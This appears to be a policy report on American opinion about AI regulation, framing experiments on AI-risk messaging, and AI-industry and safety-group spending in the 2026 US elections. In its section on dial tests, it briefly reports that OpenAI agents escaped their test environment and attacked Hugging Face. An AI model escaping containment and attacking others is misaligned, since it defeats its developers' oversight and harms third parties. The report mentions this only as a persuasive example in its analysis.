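The gap between the parties is about six points on what good rules should achieve, and 24 on whether the government has done enough. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, and some Republicans who would like more rules may not have wanted to criticise their own side. Similarly, Trump had already rejected a slowdown when the Associated Press asked about speed. This explanation is only a guess, because the polls also differ in date and sample. The figures for independents are even less reliable. Annenberg found independents more eager for regulation than Republicans, and Navigator found them less eager, but Annenberg's survey included only 115 independents, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's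 *AI Topline* (2026).

The parties disagree much more sharply about cooperation with other countries. In the Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Americans overall were therefore split almost evenly, which fits the lack of a clear preference in the seven-country experiment. Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about international agreements on climate and trade, and they can answer a question about AI coordination by applying those views, without having thought about AI.

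By June 2026, Democrats had also become more worried than Republicans about AI in general. Pew had found the reverse in 2021, when 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. Most of the change since 2023 was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell 14 points. In April 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 53 per cent of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61 per cent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

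Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of the companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports on the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 well-known companies. In 2024 OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the difference was 12 points. The gap also widened in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only one point. Its quarrel with the Pentagon may have kept it from gaining Republican goodwill as its competitors did, but the poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

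These findings are compatible, because a Republican can admire OpenAI and feel hopeful about AI while still wanting someone to check the models.

Agreement on more regulation can also disappear once there is a bill. People who want "more regulation" may have different things in mind, such as children using chatbots, electricity bills, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Legislators writing a bill have to choose among these concerns, name an agency, set penalties and decide whether state laws stay in force, and each choice gives some potential supporters a reason to object. Jacobson and colleagues saw the same pattern among state legislators.

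Partisan differences in trust make the problem worse. In a 2025 Pew survey that The Washington Times cites, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. A Democrat who wants strict controls might therefore hesitate to support the FRONTIER Act, which would let Trump's commerce secretary halt a model. Republicans could have the same doubt under a Democratic president. Navigator's respondents trusted independent experts outside government and industry most, but a politician would still have to appoint them.

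Party leaders can also turn a shared preference into a dispute. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better than he had. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would have, while 22 per cent of each party thought the two would have done about the same. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, but it is large for a subject on which most voters in both parties want the same general thing. In *Trump and AI*, 73 per cent of Republicans put safety first and 42 per cent thought Trump put innovation first, but only 18 per cent disapproved of his AI policy. If he attacked a particular safety bill, many Republicans would probably take his side.

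### How many people vote on it

Estimates of how many voters care about AI range from under 1 per cent to 56 per cent, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions. The lowest figures come from questions that allow only one answer. When The New York Times and Siena University asked voters in September 2026 which issue would matter most to their vote, 11 of more than 1,500 respondents named AI or data centres, according to El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*. AI's rank in that poll means little, because a few more answers would move it past several other minor issues.

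Other strict questions produce similar results. In June the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to describe the most important political issue in their own words, and too few mentioned AI for it to get its own category. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reminded people of AI by including it in a list of issues, but still only 1 per cent picked it as the country's biggest issue and another 3 per cent as the second biggest.

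Navigator Research lets people choose five priorities for the president and Congress, which gives secondary issues more of a chance. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 (Navigator Research, *2025 Wrapped*, 2025) to 16 per cent in September 2026 (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026), and Navigator said in October that it was still gaining. Despite this quick rise, AI remained a below-average priority, since each of December's 22 issues would have scored about 23 per cent if people had picked five at random. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, had found a similar pattern in January, when AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the year than any other.

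When respondents rate each issue separately, they can call all of them important. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. The share was 54 per cent among those who supported Democratic candidates and 34 per cent among those who supported Republicans. But AI ranked only 11th of the 16 issues listed.

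The highest figure comes from NBC's exit poll in November, in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Voters could say this about any number of issues. They had also just been through a campaign in which candidates talked about data centres constantly, whereas the New York Times poll was taken two months earlier. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, points out that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as corruption and the cost of living. Cato has a reason to play the issue down, but Pew's ranking supports its point.

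The NBC question also combined two subjects. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as covering "AI and data centers", so a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer. Data centres probably account for more of the 56 per cent. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) reports that nearly a third of those who opposed data centres in the New York Times poll cited climate-related reasons, while 18 per cent said they generally distrusted AI. The poll did not ask about AI safety. The exit poll therefore does not establish a mandate for audits of frontier models.

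Showing that AI changed anyone's vote is even harder. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which about seven in ten voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails. But voters choosing between real candidates also consider their party and their views on other issues, such as taxes and abortion.

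*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports voting intentions from an August poll of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. Voting intentions are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, but the cause could run the other way, because people who had already chosen a Democrat might adopt the candidate's view of data centres. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign would help show which came first.

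The CBS exit poll suggests that for many Republicans the issue did not outweigh party loyalty. Most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The issue could still decide a close race if it moved a few voters.

Neither party had clearly won voters' trust on AI before the election. In the New York Times poll, 42 per cent preferred Republicans on AI and 40 per cent preferred Democrats. Only 82 per cent had a preference, compared with 97 per cent on immigration. Democrats had led by five points in the Fox poll in April, and they led narrowly in October in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), in which many people were unsure or trusted neither party. AI was the only issue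 in the New York Times poll on which Democrats did not lead, and they won both chambers of Congress eight weeks later.

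## What experiments show about how AI risk is presented

Most Americans want more regulation of AI but few base their vote on it, so campaigners have looked for messages that would make people care more about it. Researchers test such messages with framing experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different accounts of an issue and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the messages.

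In a typical experiment, respondents read one short text and answer within minutes, so the results can't show whether the effect lasts a week. Respondents usually don't see the opposing arguments they would hear in a real campaign. They also report attitudes instead of casting votes. A message that works in such an experiment may therefore fail in an election.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

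Critics who focus on present harms say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

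Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so they should have differed in topic but not in tone. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group's.

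| Rating | Study | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
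| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and some would have looked true by chance.

The existential headlines raised belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, and in the first study they raised it. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms is a 0.42-point fall in concern in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third study measured this effect more precisely because it had more respondents and each rated every statement instead of one. Its margin of error was roughly 0.3 points, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 very unlikely among the Americans it sampled.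 However, it was not an exact repeat because it had no British respondents.

The control group read nothing, so part of each effect could come from reading any bad news about AI. The ratings are also rough. Respondents thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones but rated the two about equal in impact, which is strange if they took the question literally.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

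Her caution is justified, because the best version of the distraction argument is about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from articles and interviews. In this version, talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer that debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. All of this could happen without the public worrying any less about bias. A regulator also has a limited number of engineers, so if it assigns some to bioweapons tests, it has fewer to examine hiring software.

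Some legislators share the concern. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South, reports that the UK House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

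Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction caused the effects critics describe. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, but so did many academics with no company to promote. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral, but its point about causes is still fair.

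Some policy decisions fit the pattern critics predict, since the EU's code of practice and Britain's renamed institute both gave severe risks priority over discrimination. However, the companies that lobbied over the code had commercial reasons to want fewer duties, regardless of warnings about extinction, and California's legislators took up both kinds of problem in 2024. To settle the question, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and hearing time before and after a surge in warnings, such as the one in spring 2023, rather than rely on survey experiments.

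### Jobs and children against extinction

Warnings of extinction may not distract people, but they seem to be a poor way to mobilise them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages of similar length on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

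Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. They did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times. A message gets a positive score if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from rating every message as compelling.

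Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which did well regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. They want laws against catastrophic risks and argue that campaigns should work towards them by starting with everyday harms, so the result suits their strategy. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

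The scores are only relative because there was no control group. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade people, and the highest-ranked one might persuade hardly anyone. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular line, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs thought it was up to them to retrain, so they rarely saw a reason for political action, which is a serious problem for a strategy based on jobs.

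Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, who are not the usual audience for AI safety campaigns. American frontier AI bills define catastrophe largely in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a campaigner could defend most of their provisions without mentioning extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unconnected to their own lives, but they say they did not test these explanations. The first fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since people who read about existential risk became more inclined to believe in it. People may simply have found extinction a weak reason to call their representative.

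### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons that 342 Americans, from a sample of 1,101, gave for disagreeing with the 2023 extinction statement, which put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some gave more than one reason. The last column of the table is an inference from respondents' comments, not part of the research.

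| Reason | Share | Does it also count against testing or audits? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Mostly not, since many objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | Not necessarily; some of these people still wanted AI monitored |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | Yes, until the person thinks the threat is close |
| Humans will keep control | 9% | Partly, though some assumed that regulation would provide the control |
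| AI brings benefits | 9% | Only if the rules delay the benefits |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% | Not for misuse by people |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | Yes, for loss of control |

Many of these people could have supported the laws in California or Illinois. Their most common objection was to the ranking, and several named climate change as the more urgent problem. Among respondents younger than the median, 43 per cent said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28 per cent of older respondents. Rethink Priorities warned that comparing AI with other threats might provoke a backlash, but did not test this.

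The sample was not representative of the country, and people often invent reasons for an opinion after forming it. The answers also date from 2023, and "not yet" was harder to defend by 2026. One respondent pointed out that Siri could not reliably transcribe his text messages.

### Starting with present harms

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion research company Engagious, describes how this change affected people's responses to a warning. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which passages they like. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

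The script that worked with all four groups began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It moved on to emerging problems, then catastrophic ones, and finished with six specific policies, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch".

The first version of the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that warnings about future risks no longer sounded like fearmongering.

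This is compatible with the low ranking of existential risk in the October 2025 survey, whose respondents read isolated messages before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who has just heard about a real escape may find it easier to imagine a worse one.

However, the memo offers much less evidence than its confident tone suggests. Focus groups are usually small, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their dial scores. It doesn't name a sponsor either, although the client probably wanted these policies, since the memo recommends a narrative for selling them. The attack on Hugging Face may not have been the only reason the second script did better. That script also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood.

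Conservative participants reluctantly accepted particular policies but distrusted "more regulation" in general. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. In the first round, people supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of the wider public, campaigners may not need to persuade voters that AI could cause extinction, but they would still need to make voters care enough about the policies to vote on them.

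### From beliefs to policy

Changing what people believe about AI is easier than changing which rules they support. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could save energy and help the environment, others read about its electricity use and emissions, and a control group read nothing. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist, but the source made little difference.

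On a scale from −100 to 100, positive messages raised belief that AI would help the environment by 20.5 points and negative messages lowered it by 29.4. Support for environmental regulation of AI companies, measured on a similar scale, changed about a fifth as much, rising 5.4 points after negative messages and falling 4.2 after positive ones. According to the paper's summary, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but their combined effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Only the journalist's version had a significant effect, a fall of 6.0 points. The tests were also one-sided, meaning that only a change in the predicted direction could count as significant, which makes significance easier to reach.

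Companies that advertise AI's environmental benefits might therefore slightly weaken support for environmental rules. The experiment included no questions about safety testing. However, negative environmental messages lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points, so complaints about data centres may also make people more suspicious of AI in general.

In experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who learned about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns became more supportive of stopping AI development altogether and of putting safety before innovation. Even in one control group, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported a ban on AI development. Learning about a concrete, present harm can evidently increase support for a measure as broad as a ban.

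Making a remote danger feel personal does not always have this effect. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI system about how an event would affect their own lives, either a cyberattack on satellites or a shortage of medical specialists after cuts to science funding. Writing a story made each problem feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Policy attitudes moved by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

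The researchers had expected satellites to show the larger effect because that issue is less polarising. If polarisation is the reason, vivid stories about AI will persuade more people now than after the parties have taken fixed positions. But the two experiments also used different policy questions, which could account for some of the gap.

Trippenbach and colleagues' argument also depends on concern about everyday harms leading to laws that also prevent catastrophes. They argue that outrage over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing, audits and liability, which would help against worse dangers, but concede that it might lead only to age limits. The federal preemption proposals of 2026 give some reason to worry about that, since they treated child protection and catastrophic risk separately.

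### China, party cues and backlash

Arguments about China are among the most common in Washington, but experiments provide little evidence on whether they reduce support for safety rules. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment in which some people read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and others read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophe. The experiment covered competition in areas such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, not rules for commercial developers.

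Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters would choose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The poll did not compare people who had heard the argument about China with people who had not. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men feared that China would carry on if the United States restrained itself. Most of them responded by supporting a binding international agreement rather than rejecting controls.

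Engagious also tested an opposing script, which promised great gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants found many of its claims unbelievable. But the arguments listed in the memo leave out those that opponents of safety bills have used most, such as compliance costs, conflicting state laws and the race with China. The safety script did better than this weak alternative, but that is little evidence of how it would do against a well-funded campaign.

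None of these experiments told people which party supported a rule. That is a large gap, since Annenberg's poll found Democrats and Republicans far apart once a question compared Trump with Harris. Engagious came closest to testing endorsements by using the three executives, who failed to convince conservatives.

None of the experiments reports that a warning about AI made people less willing to regulate it. The closest result is from Hoes and Gilardi, where ratings of the impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this did not recur in their next study. The fall in support for environmental rules followed good news about AI, so it was ordinary persuasion and not a backlash.

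The claim that safety campaigns provoke a backlash therefore rests on the behaviour of politicians and investors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. The hostility of politicians and investors matters because they can stop a bill whatever voters think, but it does not show that the public has turned against controls.

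The experiments could also have missed a public backlash. An average can hide a minority who react angrily, and a backlash may start only when a trusted politician attacks the idea. Researchers could test this better by giving everyone the same description of the FRONTIER Act, telling some people that a Republican helped write it and others that Trump opposes binding rules, and interviewing them all again a month later.

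## The US elections of 2026

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 involved party loyalty and paid opposition, which message experiments leave out. They were also the first in which groups devoted to AI policy spent tens of millions of dollars. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. The AI industry's largest political fund lost the closest races it entered, and most of the Republicans supported by its pro-regulation rival also lost. Local voters restricted data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot.

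### A method borrowed from cryptocurrency

In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races. Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few prominent critics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno unseat Sherrod Brown, who led the Senate Banking Committee. Its candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000.

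Those attacks also worked as a warning to senators considering a strict cryptocurrency bill, even if they only suspected that Fairshake had beaten Brown. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model".

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's approach and involved some of the same people. Josh Vlasto, one of its strategists, also does communications work for Fairshake, and Andreessen and Horowitz are among Fairshake's biggest donors. Like Fairshake, it also ran advertisements about other subjects. In a Texas primary, its Republican arm ran an advertisement calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit mention of AI in the advertisement, only a reference to technology investment that would "defeat China". The safety side did the same in Utah, where it supported Representative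 Celeste Maloy and an AI-funded advertisement for her relied on praise from Trump.

Such advertisements may help a candidate win, but the victory then doesn't show what voters think of AI rules. The method also suited cryptocurrency better than AI. Cryptocurrency companies mostly wanted the same thing from Congress, whereas Anthropic wanted stricter rules than OpenAI's investors did. Far more people also had an opinion about AI than about cryptocurrency.

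### Who paid

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, with one arm for Democrats (Think Big) and one for Republicans (American Mission). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The Los Angeles Times says OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

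In April the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total may have included pledges, because in June WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* put the money raised at just over $75 million.

Brad Carson, who also leads ARI, and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit, which can take part in politics without naming its donors. Affiliated super PACs, which must name their donors, buy most of the advertisements. One, Jobs and Democracy, supports Democrats, and another, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans.

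Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February and had given $40 million by November, according to Gage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Yet filings cited in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) show that the non-profit passed nearly $10 million to one of the super PACs in a single reporting period. The transfer may still have met Anthropic's condition, since the non-profit has other, anonymous donors. But a gift reserved for advocacy frees other people's donations for advertisements, so the condition separates Anthropic from the campaign less than it seems to.

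Anthropic and OpenAI both stress that they are independent of these groups. That is a fair legal description, but a legislator who knew that OpenAI's president was paying for an opponent's advertisements would probably not be reassured. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

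The left-wing populists had much less money. Guardrails Alliance, which teachers' unions and AI-industry employees help to fund, launched in June 2026 and had about $400,000 in the bank that summer. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead a second group, Tomorrow Together. Both groups mainly attack candidates they regard as too close to the industry, and Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

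### The New York primary

In October 2025, Alex Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Sponsoring the RAISE Act had made him the obvious target for anyone who wanted to make an example of a legislator. The seat was open and safely Democratic, so the primary would almost certainly decide who won it. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the industry's spending, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on federal AI law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

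Leading the Future's advertisements at first attacked state AI laws, then moved to subjects that Manhattan Democrats cared about more. Mailings and text messages cited Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, and urged people to reject his "hypocrisy on ICE". Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work, and pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was a donor to Leading the Future.

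Another advertisement said that a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 on Bores's behalf in 2022, and added, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The group behind the advertisement objected to Bores because he regulated AI, so its appeal to AI safety suggests that its own strategists thought voters wanted it. Public First, unusually, made AI the subject of its advertising and praised the RAISE Act by name.

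Leading the Future, which had backing from within OpenAI, spent a little over $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total spent for Bores at $19 million. Most of the difference came from You Can Push Back, a super PAC of the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and from Dream NYC, whose two largest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee.

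Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39 per cent. Lasher was already the favourite, had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and had campaigned on AI safety himself. In his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

Both camps could take some satisfaction from the result. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, the author of a state AI law, and other legislators could see that sponsoring one might draw similar opposition. The safety groups had outspent it by more than two to one and failed to elect their candidate, but the winner promised much the same AI agenda. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also credits the industry's groups with making AI more visible to voters. That is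 plausible in Manhattan, though Navigator's polling showed AI rising as a national priority anyway.

The attack cost Leading the Future financial support. Brockman abandoned a second donation of $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's employees, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. If the Bores race was the main reason for his decision, the group lost about three times what it had spent on the race. In October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

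### What the groups spent

Published totals for AI money in the elections run from about $50 million to well over $100 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge, from federal filings | The two main networks, primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Transformer's tracker of federal filings, in Gage | AI super PACs to 6 November: $27.9 million on the industry side, $44.4 million from safety and populist groups |
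| $79 million | White's tracker, in Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests |
| At least $117 million | The groups themselves, in NDTV Profit | Public First, more than $63 million; Leading the Future, at least $54 million |

The trackers add up what super PACs report spending for or against candidates for Congress. The groups' own figures are probably higher because they include other spending. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and both networks also pay for staff and affiliated non-profits.

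Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to a TechCrunch count relayed in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and Stan gives about $10 million for the general election. Together these come to about $37 million, well above the tracker's $27.9 million for the whole industry side. The tracker's figure is probably an undercount, because some reports were not due until 3 December.

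By any of these counts, most of the money went into primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future reportedly thought its money did more in primaries, where candidates are less well known. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, so a preference for primaries is unlikely to fully explain the low general-election spending.

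Neither network was among the giants of the campaign. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, mostly for Republicans.

### Win rates and safe seats

According to NDTV Profit's count shortly after the election, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, or 85 per cent, with two races undecided. Public First won with 10 of its 17 candidates, or 59 per cent. Those figures alone suggest that the industry had the better campaign.

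Leading the Future did much worse in close races. By Gage's count, it entered three competitive general-election contests and lost them all. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Super PACs linked to the group spent about $4.8 million there for the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina each lost despite more than $500,000 of support. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, another of the group's candidates, also lost, in one of the two undecided races. Fortune noted that her state had not elected a Democratic senator for 44 years.

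The high overall win rate came from backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* made this point in March, when two of the group's Texas candidates, on whom American Mission had spent about $1.26 million, won their primaries outright in crowded fields. A sure winner's victory doesn't show that the advertisements persuaded anyone, though supporting one can still be sensible because a grateful member of Congress may be more willing to listen to the group.

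The losses also do not show that the advertisements failed. Most of the money for Graham arrived in the final weeks, as her seat began to look vulnerable. A group that spends late on struggling candidates will have a poor record even if it helps each of them a little. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare Graham's result with those of similar Republicans in similar states who had no AI money behind them.

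Any assessment of the results must also allow for the national swing to the Democrats, who gained more than 40 House seats. Most of the Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Most of its Republicans lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The same network funded both groups, so party explains the difference better than the network's money or its position on AI.

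Gage reports that all 11 of the populists' targets lost, though that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because he appears on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from California, so a swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for his opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. His defeat is the best evidence in these elections for the punishing strategy, but it is one race, and incumbents lose for many local reasons.

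Helping a candidate win also did not guarantee that candidate's support. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". The industry may not need loyal allies, though, because stopping a bill is much easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

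### Data centres

The industry's clearest defeat came in local votes on data centres. Voters in ten states considered 41 measures on 3 November and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for some industrial projects. Other totals differ, partly because they cover different periods. Chen's *Election results 2026* cites Ballotpedia's count for the whole of 2026, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went against developers.

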